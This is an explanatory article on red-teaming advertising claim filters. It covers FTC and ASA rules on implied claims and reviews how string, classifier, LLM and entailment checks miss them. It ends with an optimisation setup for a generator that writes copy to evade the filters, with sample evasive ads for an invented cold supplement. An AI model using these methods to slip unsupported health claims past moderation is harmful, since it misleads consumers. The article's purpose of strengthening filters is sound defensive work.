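# Red-teaming marketing claim filters with adversarial copy generators

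## Forbidden claims, implied claims and what a red team looks for

A claim filter automatically passes or blocks advertising copy according to the claims it finds there. Advertisers run claim filters on drafts, and advertising platforms run them on the ads that customers submit, to stop forbidden claims. These are statements about a product that an ad may not convey because they are false, unsupported or banned, and a typical example is that a food supplement prevents or cures an illness. Ads that make this claim are common. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising regulator, found thousands of supplement ads at risk of breaking the rules, as Nicolle reported in *Thousands of supplement ads at risk of non-compliance, ASA investigation finds* (2026). Marketing Beat's *ASA bans supplement ads claiming to ‘treat or cure’ autism and ADHD* covers rulings against three sellers,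 EllaOla, Get Dopa and Healthbio, whose ads the ASA's AI detection system had flagged.

Red-teaming a claim filter means attacking it under test conditions to find copy that it passes but should block. A text generator can do this by writing many candidate ads, guided by a score that favours wording that passes the filter but still conveys the forbidden claim to readers. The filter's owner then trains a better filter on the copy this finds. Most of the difficulty is in deciding whether an ad still conveys the forbidden claim, a question lawyers were debating long before text generators existed.

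### Express and implied claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, distinguishes express claims, which an ad states literally, from implied claims, which readers infer from the ad. The FTC illustrates the difference with an imaginary mouthwash in its advice to small businesses. "ABC Mouthwash prevents colds" is an express claim. "ABC Mouthwash kills the germs that cause colds" makes the same claim by implication, because a reasonable reader will conclude that a product that kills the germs also prevents colds. The advertiser needs proof of prevention in both cases.

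The *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2022), in which FTC staff explain how they interpret health advertising, gives harder examples. In one, an ad for a vitamin supplement states that 90% of cardiologists regularly take the product. Even if the figure is correct, the ad may still be deceptive, because it likely also implies that the vitamin benefits the heart, and the figure is not evidence of that. In another, an ad for a children's drink shows the straw curling around a child like a barrier while a second child sneezes at her. The picture implies that the drink protects against colds and other airborne infections.

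Some forbidden claims need much less interpretation. *R^3* (2026), a paper on rewriting ads that break the rules, lists four prohibited types: claims that cite specific figures, absolute claims ("essential for every woman"), superlatives such as "No.1", and exaggerations of what a product does. The first three are visible in the wording. But an ad can convey that a supplement prevents colds without using the words "prevent" or "cold".

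Indirect wording is normal in advertising. In a 1982 study discussed in *A Formalism and an Algorithm for Computing Pragmatic Inferences and Detecting Infelicities*, the linguist Geis observed that television commercials convey most of their information through what the words suggest or take for granted. US law holds advertisers equally responsible for what they state and what they suggest, although Geis said that a suggestion commits them less, which may be true in conversation. *Entailed Between the Lines* (Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for language models, between conclusions that follow explicitly from a text and those it only implies. It reports that the leading models and datasets for this kind of inference handled implied conclusions poorly, and that training on examples of them helped. The paper covers communication in general, not ads, so it gives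 claim filters a usable definition but doesn't measure how well they work.

### Net impression

The FTC decides what an ad claims by its net impression, which is what consumers acting reasonably would understand from the text, product name, charts and images taken together. In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, the FTC (1983) said it would examine "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately".

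The most important example for filters in the FTC staff guidance is an ad for a herbal supplement named "Cold Away". The ad says the product strengthens the immune system and so keeps the nose and throat healthy in winter, and its pictures show people sneezing and coughing. It never explicitly says that users will get fewer colds. FTC staff concluded that the name, the pictures and the reference to winter likely convey to consumers that the product helps prevent colds. They reached the same conclusion without the name and pictures, based only on the references to the nose, throat and winter.

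A filter designer cannot solve this problem with a list of approved phrases. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has primary responsibility for supplement labels, and the FTC has it for ads. The FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide on Structure/Function Claims* (2002) allows "supports the immune system" on a label, because the immune system does more than fight disease, but not "supports the body's ability to resist infection". The FDA treats no single word as decisive, so "support" or "maintain" can still imply a disease claim in some contexts. The FTC does not apply the FDA's distinction to ads, so a phrase that is acceptable on a label may still help to convey a forbidden claim in an ad.

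An advertiser can be held responsible for an implied claim it did not intend. In October 2025 a Facebook ad for Humantra electrolyte sachets featured a speaker whose headaches and brain fog had lasted "until I found Humantra". The company told the ASA that it had not meant to suggest any medicinal property, but the ASA upheld the complaint because people would understand the ad to mean that the product could treat or cure disease. In a case closer to machine-written copy, a seller of supplements for autistic children blamed an automated feature that inserts keywords into ads, and the ASA upheld that complaint too. In the United States, intent counts only against the advertiser, since the FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the advertiser intended it.

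The FTC does not treat every misreading of an ad as deception. The 1983 statement repeats a remark from a 1963 decision that a few misguided people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and that a baker elsewhere does not deceive anyone by selling it. The FTC also generally allows puffery, meaning boasts too vague or inflated for ordinary consumers to take seriously. But an ad can be deceptive even if only a minority of readers take the false meaning. If an ad has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. For ads aimed at a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would respond.

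A disclaimer does not always stop a claim from misleading consumers. US supplement labels must carry a notice beside certain claims that the product is "not intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease". In a December 2025 letter to the industry, the FDA discussed requests to amend the rule on where the notice must appear. In advertising, FTC staff consider a disclosure insufficient if a significant minority of consumers still take away the misleading claim. In red-teaming, a generator may produce copy with a disclaimer that satisfies the filter but barely changes what readers believe.

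### A 2026 ruling: "A Smarter Start"

Noom's tagline "A Smaller Dose. A Smarter Start." makes no express health claim. The telehealth company uses it to sell low doses of GLP-1 drugs, a class of weight-loss medicine. Eli Lilly, which makes competing drugs, challenged the tagline before the National Advertising Division (NAD), the American advertising industry's self-regulator. The NAD ruled against Noom in a decision announced in May by its parent organisation, BBB National Programs, in *National Advertising Division Recommends Noom Modify or Discontinue “A Smaller Dose...”* (2026). It found that one message readers could reasonably take from the tagline was that the smaller dose itself brings a measurable health benefit, and that Noom had not supported this claim.

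*Stay ADvised* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm DWT, explains the reasoning. "Smarter" may be puffery on its own, but Noom's ad placed it straight after "a smaller dose" and above a picture of a vial bearing the words "Microdose" and "GLP-1", which tied it to a measurable property of the product. The NAD had reasoned similarly about the charcoal slogan "A Bigger Briquet is a Better Briquet", although there the link came from the grammar rather than from position and imagery. Noom replied that "smarter" referred to its whole behaviour-change programme, but the ads did not mention the programme prominently enough, and some versions left it out. The pages the ads linked to also described the microdose as "easy on your body".

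Noom disagreed with the conclusion but agreed to comply. EMARKETER's *Pharma prevails in dispute over weight loss microdose marketing* reports that Noom's replacement tagline was "A smaller dose for an easy, low-cost start." Only readers' responses could show whether "easy" still makes some of them think of side effects. Neither BBB National Programs nor DWT mentions a consumer survey in the original dispute, so the case shows how expert reviewers interpreted the original tagline, but not how many readers would interpret it the same way.

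### The winter supplement

Tarn, an invented product, is a daily capsule that its maker advertises in winter. The maker has no evidence that Tarn prevents colds, so its ads may not state or imply that it does. The name has no association with health and doesn't contribute to an ad's net impression. Because every test ad also shows the same plain picture of the box, any difference between ads in what readers believe should come from the copy.

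The forbidden claim needs exact wording too. For Tarn, it is that *taking Tarn makes a person less likely to catch a cold*. A reader who believes that Tarn shortens colds, or that it is good for general health, has inferred a different claim. The maker might have no evidence for those claims either, but a team that counts them all together will not know which claims its filter missed.

### What counts as an evasion

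Let $x$ be a piece of copy and $c$ the forbidden claim. The filter $F$ returns either pass or block for each $x$. Let $s_c(x)$ be the share of readers who take $c$ from $x$, as a copy test measures it. A copy test is a survey experiment in which people see an ad and report what it told them, with a correction for those who would have given the same answer after a harmless version. Then $x$ is an evasion of $F$, for claim $c$ and threshold $t$, when

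$$F(x)=\text{pass}\quad\text{and}\quad s_c(x)\ge t.$$

Like the Danish pastry remark, the threshold keeps a handful of odd readings from counting as a discovery. Four pieces of copy for Tarn show that both conditions are necessary. The shares are assumptions for illustration, though the FTC staff's view of "Cold Away" makes the last share plausible.

| Copy | Filter | Share who take the claim | Result |
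|---|---|---|---|
| "Tarn prevents colds." | Block | At least $t$ | The filter worked |
| "Tarn comes in boxes of thirty." | Pass | Below $t$ | Lawful copy, rightly passed |
| "Tarn will not stop you catching colds." | Block | Below $t$ | A false alarm |
| "Tarn helps maintain a healthy nose and throat all winter." | Pass | At least $t$ | An evasion |

The first ad would mislead nearly everyone who saw it, but the filter blocks it, so it exposes no weakness. The second ad is the more common trap. A generator scored only on getting past the filter will drift towards copy about boxes, and a team could report that 95% of its attempts passed without having found a single evasion. The third ad reveals the opposite fault, because the filter blocks a lawful ad that looks like a violation. Such examples, called hard negatives, are useful in training because a filter could otherwise eliminate evasions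 by blocking everything.

The definition covers express claims as well as implied ones. An advertiser can misspell an express claim so that a word list misses it but people can still read it easily, and that copy meets both conditions. Whether copy counts as an evasion also depends on the filter and threshold. If the team retrains $F$ and the new version blocks the nose-and-throat ad, the ad no longer evades that filter, although it is just as misleading as before. Raising $t$ can only remove items from the list of evasions, so a count of them means little without the value of $t$.

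### The red-teaming loop

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines the term as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". People often use it more loosely, for any testing of AI. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, objects to that use and treats red-teaming as one phase of a broader process. The narrower sense is the right one for a claim filter, because a search for evasions can prove that the filter has flaws, but finding none may only mean that the search was weak.

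The generator writes candidate ads for Tarn, and the filter passes some and blocks the rest. A judge, a second model standing in for human readers, estimates how strongly each surviving ad conveys the forbidden claim, and the generator uses these scores to guide its next attempts. Since the judge can be wrong, and a generator that is optimizing for high scores will tend to find its errors, the team shows the best candidates to people in a copy test. Ads that passed the filter and conveyed the forbidden claim to people in the test enter the filter's training data as hard positives, which are violating examples that look harmless. The team also adds hard negatives to keep the filter from blocking too much. The loop then repeats with the retrained filter.

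No published study appears to run all five parts on advertising claims with human readers. The nearest is *TeamCMU at Touché* (2025), which studies ads that a generator blends into a conversational search engine's answers. The team used a classifier's feedback to steer the generator past detection, and trained the classifier on progressively harder examples to make it more robust. But the classifier was meant to detect whether an ad was present, regardless of what the ad claimed. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes a model that writes hard positives and hard negatives for ad moderation, where the violation is a misleading mismatch between an ad and its landing page. *ARGUS* (2026) tests a filter on ads that break a platform's policies and disguise the violation with tricks such as replacing words with others that sound alike. These three studies mainly address the first condition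 of an evasion, getting past the filter. A copy test has to measure separately how many readers would take a forbidden claim from the copy.

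## How string, classifier and entailment checks work and what each misses

A claim filter can search an ad for listed words, compare it with ads that people have already labelled, or test what follows from it. Three pieces of copy for Tarn show how differently these methods behave:

- The express claim: "Tarn prevents colds."
- The denial: "Tarn will not stop you catching colds."
- The testimonial: "Half of Ines's office was off sneezing in January. Ines takes Tarn every morning. She has not missed a day this winter."

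No sentence in the testimonial credits Tarn with anything, but readers will probably conclude that Tarn kept Ines from catching colds. In the examples below, we assume that every sentence is true and that enough readers draw this conclusion for the testimonial to count as evading any filter that passes it.

### String checks

A string check compares the text of an ad with a list of words, phrases or patterns, such as "prevent" followed within five words by "cold". The software usually standardizes the text first, for example by converting it to lower case, and then blocks the ad if any entry matches. The check takes almost no computing power, gives the same answer every time, and lets the operator show the advertiser which word caused the block. Few methods work better for rules about wording itself, such as a ban on "No.1".

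If "cold" is on the list, the check blocks both the express claim and the denial. If the operator replaces it with "prevents colds", the denial passes, but so does "Tarn keeps colds away". The operator can add that phrase too, but would have to keep adding others. The testimonial passes every version because the only word in it that hints at colds is "sneezing", and a platform that listed "sneezing" would block ads for tissues and hay-fever tablets.

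Even with a good phrase list, exact matching can miss a claim when its wording changes. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026), a study of advertorials (paid pages that resemble news articles), used lists of exact phrases in each language. The researchers avoided machine translation because a translated page might no longer match the phrases. A copywriter can cause the same kind of mismatch by rewording a sentence.

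Longer lists of suspicious words don't always help. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tried word lists on the related task of detecting ads that a language model had blended into a search chatbot's answers. A list of positive and exaggerating words from a 1960s content-analysis dictionary did worse than random guessing. A list of the 200 words that best predicted an ad in the training data did better, but still worse than every other method in the study.

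### Classifiers trained on examples

A classifier check uses a model trained on labelled ads. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. For a new ad, the model returns a score between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks the ad if the score is above the operator's chosen cutoff. Two measures of the filter's performance are recall, the share of violating ads that it blocks, and precision, the share of blocked ads that violate the rules. A lower cutoff raises recall but usually lowers precision.

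A classifier's behavior depends heavily on its training examples. If most of the violating ads contain "prevents" or "cures", the model can fit the labels by relying on those words, which makes it little more than a weighted word list. It would then block the express claim, and probably the denial too, because the two share most of their vocabulary. It would pass the testimonial, which looks like any harmless customer story.

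Heineking and colleagues measured how badly this kind of dependence hurts ad detectors. They trained seven detectors on 32,727 chatbot responses, of which 10,311 contained an ad in a naive style. They then had language models write new ads for the test responses in four other styles, each combining an overt or covert presentation with a rational or emotional appeal. A covert ad hides its promotional purpose, for instance by mentioning the product as one option among several. A rational appeal cites features such as price or battery life, and an emotional one targets feelings. The products, their selling points and the surrounding answers stayed the same. They also repeated this with newer language models, which gave nine new test sets of 1,904 ads each.

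The covert, rational ads from the newer models were the hardest for nearly every detector to catch. The table compares recall on those ads with recall on the original style.

| Detector | Unit it labels | Recall, original style | Recall, covert and rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | One sentence | 91.4% | 43.0% |
| Support-vector machine | One sentence | 81.2% | 50.8% |
| MiniLM | Pair of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
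| MPNet | Pair of sentences | 92.6% | 59.2% |
| ModernBERT | Pair of sentences | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| BERT | Each word, in context | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT | Each word, in context | 99.8% | 98.9% |

Recall collapsed for the random forest and the support-vector machine, which are older, lightweight methods. The other five are transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Those that labelled pairs of sentences lost a good deal of recall, while those that labelled each word, using the whole response as context, mostly held up. At worst, the word-level ModernBERT missed 22 of 1,904 ads, compared with 3 in the original style. The researchers suggest that context lets such a model detect combinations, such as a positive adjective that refers to a product name. Most of the transformers, though, found more of the overt, emotional ads than of the ads in the style they had trained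 on.

ModernBERT's success does not carry over easily to claim filters, because its task was to detect the presence of an ad. A claim filter's input is always an ad, and lawful copy for Tarn also attaches positive adjectives to the product's name. The failure of the sentence-level detectors probably does carry over, because the testimonial spreads its claim across three sentences and a model that scores them one at a time cannot detect it. The study's ad writers also had no access to the detectors' scores, so the test was milder than one using a generator optimised against the classifier.

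### Models prompted with the written policy

An operator can also give a general-purpose language model the ad and the written rule and ask whether the ad breaks the rule. When the rule changes, the operator edits the prompt and needs no new training data. The prompt can tell the model to consider what the ad implies. A capable model should block the express claim and pass the denial, and it has a reasonable chance of blocking the testimonial.

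The most relevant published scores are low. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models on EVADE, a collection of evasive Chinese e-commerce content that experts labelled for policy violations, in *Structuring Reasoning for Complex Rules Beyond Flat Representations*. EVADE holds 2,833 texts and 13,961 images in six product categories, and its prompts contain the advertising rules. On the study's partial-accuracy measure, GPT-4.1 scored 53.2% and DeepSeek-R1 60.9%. Health products were the hardest category for all four large models tested. GPT-4.1 scored 34.4% on them and DeepSeek-R1 41.0%, although both scored about 74% on weight products.

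Models struggled partly because the rules overlap and they lost track of which one applied. The researchers gave smaller models a template with three steps: form an overall judgment, collect evidence on points where errors are likely, and then revise the judgment. This raised the score of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, from 34.1% to 62.5%, though it reached only 41.4% on health products. The researchers selected the templates using a fifth of the EVADE dataset, so some of the gain may be specific to that dataset.

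A company with hundreds of rules must also decide which ones to put in the prompt. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (Purpura, Chen and Shinde, 2026) describes a system from the bank Capital One that starts from 460 requirements. It retrieves the 50 most similar to the draft, and a small language model then judges the draft against each one and explains its verdict. The best version, a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters, was right 66.5% of the time on test data where guessing would give 50%. Most of the other versions scored close to 50%. The best training reward was based on how much wording the model's explanation shared with a reference explanation, and ignored whether the verdict was correct. Adding a reward for correct verdicts reduced accuracy to 61.1%.

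The test data limit what this shows about implied claims. The researchers used a language model to turn compliant drafts into violating ones and kept only those that the same model then classified as violations, so the test excluded any violation too subtle for that model to detect. They also counted the small model's unreadable outputs, about 5% of the total for its best version, as "no violation". A live filter with that default would pass any ad that produced an unreadable output.

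A model can reach the correct verdict and give a legal explanation without having applied the law. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (2025) tested two small models on undisclosed influencer ads. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite found more of the hidden ads, while GPT-5-nano was more precise. Accuracy was high overall, but the paper warns that the models may have recognised promotional style without understanding the legal rule. Recognising that style would not help a claim filter, since lawful ads are promotional too.

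Much stronger models than these were available by late 2026, so a filter built on one would probably score higher. It is less clear that the order of difficulty, with health claims at the bottom, would change.

### Ads with pictures and speech

Multimodal reviewers examine images and sound as well as text, which they must do to judge an ad by its net impression. *BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented example, a system from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that was trained to moderate video ads. The system takes video frames and a transcript of the speech, and produces a chain of reasoning and a verdict. The verdict names a broad scenario, such as false marketing, and a specific violation, such as exaggerated income.

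In the first stage of training, software took 16 evenly spaced frames from each video, scored them for similarity to seven risk phrases such as "illegal content", and kept three. A large vision-language model then wrote step-by-step reasoning about those frames and the transcript, and the team trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model to produce similar reasoning. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the smaller model for the right scenario and violation type, for the right format, and for reasoning that a separate guide model rated as sound. Strict accuracy, which requires both the scenario and the violation type to be right, rose from 70.1% before this training to 78.3% after the first stage. Rewarding correct labels raised it to 80.1%, and adding the guide model's critique raised it to 91.4%.

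The results for harmless ads are less clear. BLM-Guard recognised 78.1% of them, a lower share than five of the eight competing models, although the paper describes its results as the strongest on every metric. The paper also reports 98.6% accuracy on ads with a severity level of "none", which is hard to reconcile with the 78.1%. If the lower figure is right, BLM-Guard flags about 22% of harmless ads. It could then reach its reported precision of 97.6% only because roughly nine in ten test ads were violations. If one in twenty ads on a platform were a violation, the same error rates would give a precision of about 19%, so about four in five blocked ads would be harmless.

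BLM-Guard could also miss a claim outside the parts of the video it examines. The team left out text recognition because on-screen text in short videos was often noisy, so the model receives captions only as part of the image. A frame of one child sneezing near another might not resemble any of the seven risk phrases. The evaluation used real ads, but none reworded to get past the system.

*Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) turns written rules into programs. A language model breaks each rule into simple yes-or-no statements about objects, text and relationships in an image, joined by "and", "or" and "not". Vision tools test each statement, and the program combines the answers. This makes the rules easy to update. Until 2022, the UK advertising code's test for gambling ads was whether they appealed more to children than to adults. The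 test is now whether they appeal strongly to children, regardless of their appeal to adults. When the researchers recompiled the rule, a casino ad with a cartoon mascot changed from compliant to violating, as it had in the regulator's own rulings.

The paper tests the method on images of ads with Gemma 4 26B, a mid-sized open model. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 57.1 out of 100 with the rule text placed in the prompt and 74.9 with compiled rules. Recall with compiled rules was only 69.8%, so the system missed about three violations in ten. The paper also shows stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, wrongly passing images that broke a rule.

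Compiled rules suit requirements that someone can spell out in advance. A rule could catch the testimonial only if someone had thought to include a statement such as "the ad shows a person staying well while using the product". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their system only deduces consequences from explicit rules and cannot reason by analogy from earlier cases. Judgments about net impression often rely on such analogies, as when the NAD compared Noom's tagline with an old slogan for charcoal.

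### Two uses of entailment

An entailment check compares two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. A model labels the hypothesis as entailed by the premise, contradicted by it, or neutral, usually with a probability for each label. A claim filter can use these labels in two ways that catch different things.

In a support check, the premise is the advertiser's product data and the hypothesis is a sentence from the ad. The filter blocks the ad if the data do not support the sentence. *FaithLens* (2025), a paper on detecting unsupported statements, gives the example of a claim that two US laws, the Lanham Act and the FTC Act, prohibit deceptive advertising. The source document covers only the FTC Act, so the correct output is that the document does not fully support the claim, even though the claim is true.

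In a forbidden-claim check, the premise is the whole ad and the hypothesis is the forbidden claim. The filter blocks the ad if the model labels the claim as entailed.

Suppose Tarn's product file contains its ingredients, a signed statement from Ines and her employer's attendance records. The support check blocks the express claim because nothing in the file supports it. It also blocks the denial, because the maker's lack of evidence that Tarn prevents colds does not show that Tarn fails to prevent them. It checks the testimonial one sentence at a time and passes each sentence. The forbidden-claim check easily blocks the express claim and passes the denial, so only the testimonial is hard for it to judge.

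Strict logic cannot help with that case. Let $D$ be the product file, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the sentences of the ad and $c$ the forbidden claim. If the file entails every sentence, it also entails all of them together. If the sentences together strictly entailed $c$, the file would entail $c$ as well:

$$D\models x_1\wedge\dots\wedge x_n\quad\text{and}\quad x_1\wedge\dots\wedge x_n\models c\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D\models c.$$

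But Tarn's file contains no support for $c$, so any ad that passes an accurate support check will also pass a strictly logical forbidden-claim check. Readers of the testimonial infer $c$ even though it doesn't logically follow. They assume that the advertiser put the three sentences together for a reason, and the obvious reason is that Tarn kept Ines well.

*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) describes several inferences that readers make but that do not logically follow from the text. From "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her", readers infer that the fight came first and often that it contributed to the decision, but the sentence would still be true if John had decided the day before the fight. Readers also tend to treat "if" as "only if". "If you skip Tarn, you may catch a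 cold" is true because anyone may catch a cold, but it suggests that people who take Tarn will not.

They propose a remedy called claim expansion, in which a language model lists the inferences readers are likely to draw from a statement and a logical checker tests each one against the evidence. The statement's score is the share of inferences that pass. They have not tested the idea, and an average suits a claim filter poorly, because an ad with nine harmless inferences and one forbidden one would score 0.9. It would be better to block an ad whenever any likely inference matches the forbidden claim. The model could still invent inferences that no reader would draw, which would block lawful ads.

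Researchers disagree about what entailment models should learn. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that some entailment datasets record what people commonly accept, which it calls "entailment by democracy". A model can score well on them by copying human reasoning errors. Chan and colleagues want models to keep some of those errors, and argue that training them to conform to formal logic could make them worse at predicting what readers infer. In a claim filter, the support check should be strict, since a plausible guess is not evidence. The forbidden-claim check should follow what readers infer, including their mistakes, because the legal test is what reasonable consumers understand. An operator who uses one model with the same instructions for both checks will probably get one of them wrong.

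Some ads mislead by what they leave out. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) covers an equivalent problem in company filings. Its annotators labelled a passage as misleading if it gave investors a distorted impression, even if no part of it was explicitly false on its own. One example attributes a rise in revenue to customer demand and omits that the company had recorded sales too early. The annotators judged each passage alongside evidence from enforcement cases, and a forbidden-claim check might likewise need the product file as well as the copy. If the file showed that Ines had worked from home all winter, the testimonial would be more misleading than you could tell from its text alone.

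### Tests on implied entailment

Havaldar and colleagues tested how well models handle inferences that strict logic leaves out. They count a hypothesis as entailed if it is definitely correct given the premise. The entailment is explicit if the hypothesis follows directly from the words and grammar, for example as a paraphrase. It is implied if the reader has to add something, such as logical reasoning, world knowledge, conversational conventions or an understanding of figurative language. In one example, Diane invites Sophie to a party and Sophie replies that she is too tired. The text explicitly entails that Sophie claims to be tired, and implies that she would prefer not to go.

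The INLI dataset has 10,000 premises, each with an implied entailment, an explicit entailment, a neutral hypothesis and a contradiction. Google's Gemini-Pro model generated the premises and hypotheses from four existing collections of indirect answers and social norms. To check the quality, three people labelled each of 200 sampled pairs. The majority label matched the dataset's for 93.5% of all sampled pairs and 94% of the implied entailments.

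The researchers then trained T5-XXL, a language model from 2020, on each of four standard entailment datasets and tested it on INLI. They also estimated how many of the entailments in each standard dataset were implied.

| Training dataset | Share of its entailments that are implied | Accuracy on implied entailments | Accuracy on explicit entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 9.3% | 50.0% | 94.3% |
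| MNLI | 3.7% | 52.8% | 96.5% |
| WANLI | 5.5% | 52.5% | 90.5% |
| ANLI | 15.7% | 71.4% | 98.3% |

A forbidden-claim check with these error rates would catch nearly every paraphrase of the claim but only about half of the implied versions. The exception is the model trained on ANLI, a dataset built from examples that fooled existing models. ANLI also has the largest share of implied entailments. Four datasets are too few to prove that this caused the difference, but training on INLI supports the explanation. T5-XXL trained on all four standard datasets scored 77.8% on INLI when implied and explicit entailments counted as one label. After further training on INLI, it scored 90.9%, and its accuracy on the standard datasets changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points.

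In the harder version of the test, models must distinguish implied entailments from explicit ones. T5-XXL, trained on INLI, labelled 88.5% of the implied entailments correctly. Larger models from 2024, prompted with eight examples, scored between 60.8% (GPT-4o) and 73.8% (Claude 3 Sonnet). These scores understate how useful the larger models would be in a filter, because labelling an implied entailment as explicit counted as an error, even though a filter would block the ad under either label.

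Training on implied examples helped less when the test material was of a different kind. A model trained only on INLI's conversations scored 69.5% on its social situations, and one trained only on social situations scored 79.6% on conversations. Ads are neither, so a filter trained on INLI would probably lose accuracy on them too. Some of the accuracy also came from cues in the hypotheses. When Havaldar and colleagues tested for such cues, a model given only the hypotheses still labelled 68.4% of the implied entailments correctly. They judged the overall result to be in line with other datasets. A forbidden-claim check uses the same hypothesis for every ad, so these cues can't help it distinguish ads that imply the claim from ads that don't.

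A more basic problem is that these datasets treat a hypothesis as "definitely correct" if most annotators accept it, whereas under advertising rules an ad can be deceptive even if it misleads only a minority of readers. If a quarter of readers concluded from an ad that Tarn prevents colds, most annotators might well label the claim neutral, and a model trained on such labels would pass the ad. The model's probability doesn't solve this, because it measures confidence in a label rather than the share of readers who take the claim from the ad, $s_c(x)$.

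Later work has built on INLI but has not updated the test. *One Sentence, Two Embeddings* (2025) used it to train a model that represents a sentence's explicit and implicit meanings separately. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues, 2026) asked Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini, both old by 2026, to draw inferences from 30 short texts and compared their judgments with those of 280 people. On texts about social situations, Mistral Large 2 rejected 22.5% of the candidate inferences as wrong, while people rejected 7.0%. In a claim filter, a model that is stricter than readers will miss implied claims. The gap was much smaller on shorter, more factual texts, where people were stricter too, but different groups of people judged the two sets of texts.

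Model developers now mostly report general reasoning benchmarks, and *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) notes that results on specific entailment datasets have become scarce. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do much better on INLI than those of 2024, but no published score seems to confirm this, and INLI contains no ads.

### Stacking the checks

An operator can run several checks and block an ad if any of them flags it. For the three pieces of Tarn copy, the string check has "cold" on its list, and the classifier was trained on ads that mostly make express claims.

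| Copy | String check | Classifier check | Support check | Forbidden-claim check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express claim | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Denial | Block | Block | Block | Pass |
| Testimonial | Pass | Pass | Pass | Uncertain |

Three checks wrongly block the denial, and only one might stop the testimonial. Adding checks in this way cannot reduce the number of lawful ads the filter blocks, and usually increases it. If three checks each wrongly block 5% of lawful ads, and their errors are independent, together they block 14%.

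The benefit depends on whether the checks miss the same ads. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the shares of violating ads that two checks miss. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss})=m_1m_2+\operatorname{Cov}(M_1,M_2),$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ equal 1 for an ad that the respective check misses and 0 otherwise. If each check misses 10% and the misses are independent, the covariance is zero and only 1% of violating ads get through. If both checks miss exactly the same ads, 10% get through and the extra check achieves nothing.

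The advertising-styles study by Heineking and colleagues is one of the few sources that measure how much detectors' misses overlap. It uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of ads both detectors missed divided by the number at least one missed. MiniLM and MPNet had the most similar misses, with an average index of 0.452 across the ten test sets. Given their recall on each set, the average would have been about 0.10 if their misses were independent. On the covert, rational ads from newer models, MiniLM missed 37.3% and MPNet 40.8%. Both would miss the same 15% of these ads if their misses were independent, but about 24% if the average index applies to this test set.

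One reason for the overlap is that some copy is hard for every check. Suppose half of all violating ads make express claims, and each of two checks misses 2% of these. The other half make implied claims, and each check misses 50% of those. Even if the checks err independently within each half, about 12.5% of the violating ads get past both. Multiplying the two checks' overall miss rates, 26% each, would give only 6.8%.

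Training data can also cause different checks to miss the same claims. Kuaishou's collection includes ads that a rule-based moderation system had flagged, and its lawful examples include popular ads with few complaints. An ad with an implied claim that the rules missed and viewers did not report could therefore enter the data as lawful, and a classifier trained on it would learn to repeat the mistake. Classifier and entailment checks can also share weaknesses if the operator built both on the same language model or used the same model to label their training data.

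Combining checks that work differently should therefore catch more than combining several of the same kind. For most detectors in the advertising-styles study, the detector with the most similar misses was of the same type. The random forest's misses, for example, were closest to those of the support-vector machine. This favours pairing a classifier with a forbidden-claim check rather than with a second classifier, although no published test seems to have measured how often a classifier and a forbidden-claim check miss the same implied advertising claims.

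The order of the checks matters if an early stage can clear an ad, or part of a review, without passing it on. Operators have good reason to allow this, since checking every ad against every rule with a large model is expensive, but the misses from each stage add up. In the Capital One system, the retrieval stage found 89% of the relevant requirements, and the best judging model caught 74% of the violations it examined. If those errors are independent, the whole system catches about 66% of violations. A better judging model would still miss violations of requirements that the retrieval stage left out.

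All these figures come from ads whose writers could not see the filter's decisions. Optimising a generator against the whole stack selects for copy that every check misses, so the team cannot work out the stack's misses from each check's separate score and needs to measure them on the complete stack.

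## How a generator searches for copy that passes

A red team uses the filter's decisions to guide the generator toward copy that every check in the stack misses. The search optimizes only the score used to rank drafts, so any fault in that score shows up in the copy.

### The objective

Nobody can run a copy test on every draft, so during the search the judge's estimate $J_c(x)$, a number between 0 and 1, stands in for $s_c(x)$, the share of readers who take the forbidden claim from the copy. A fluency score $Q(x)$ keeps out copy that no advertiser would print. The search looks for

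$$\max_x J_c(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(x)=\text{pass}\ \text{ and }\ Q(x)\ge q,$$

where $q$ is the lowest acceptable fluency. Strictly, an evasion only needs to reach the threshold $t$. The search aims higher because the judge makes mistakes, and a draft it puts barely above $t$ could easily fall short with real readers.

Four drafts for Tarn, with invented scores, show what each term does.

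| Draft | Judge's estimate | Filter | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tarn prevents colds." | 0.97 | Block | High |
| "Tarn comes in boxes of thirty." | 0.01 | Pass | High |
| "Tarn helps maintain a healthy nose and throat all winter." | 0.60 | Pass | High |
| "Tarn winter nose no sneeze Tarn office all well." | 0.70 | Pass | Low |

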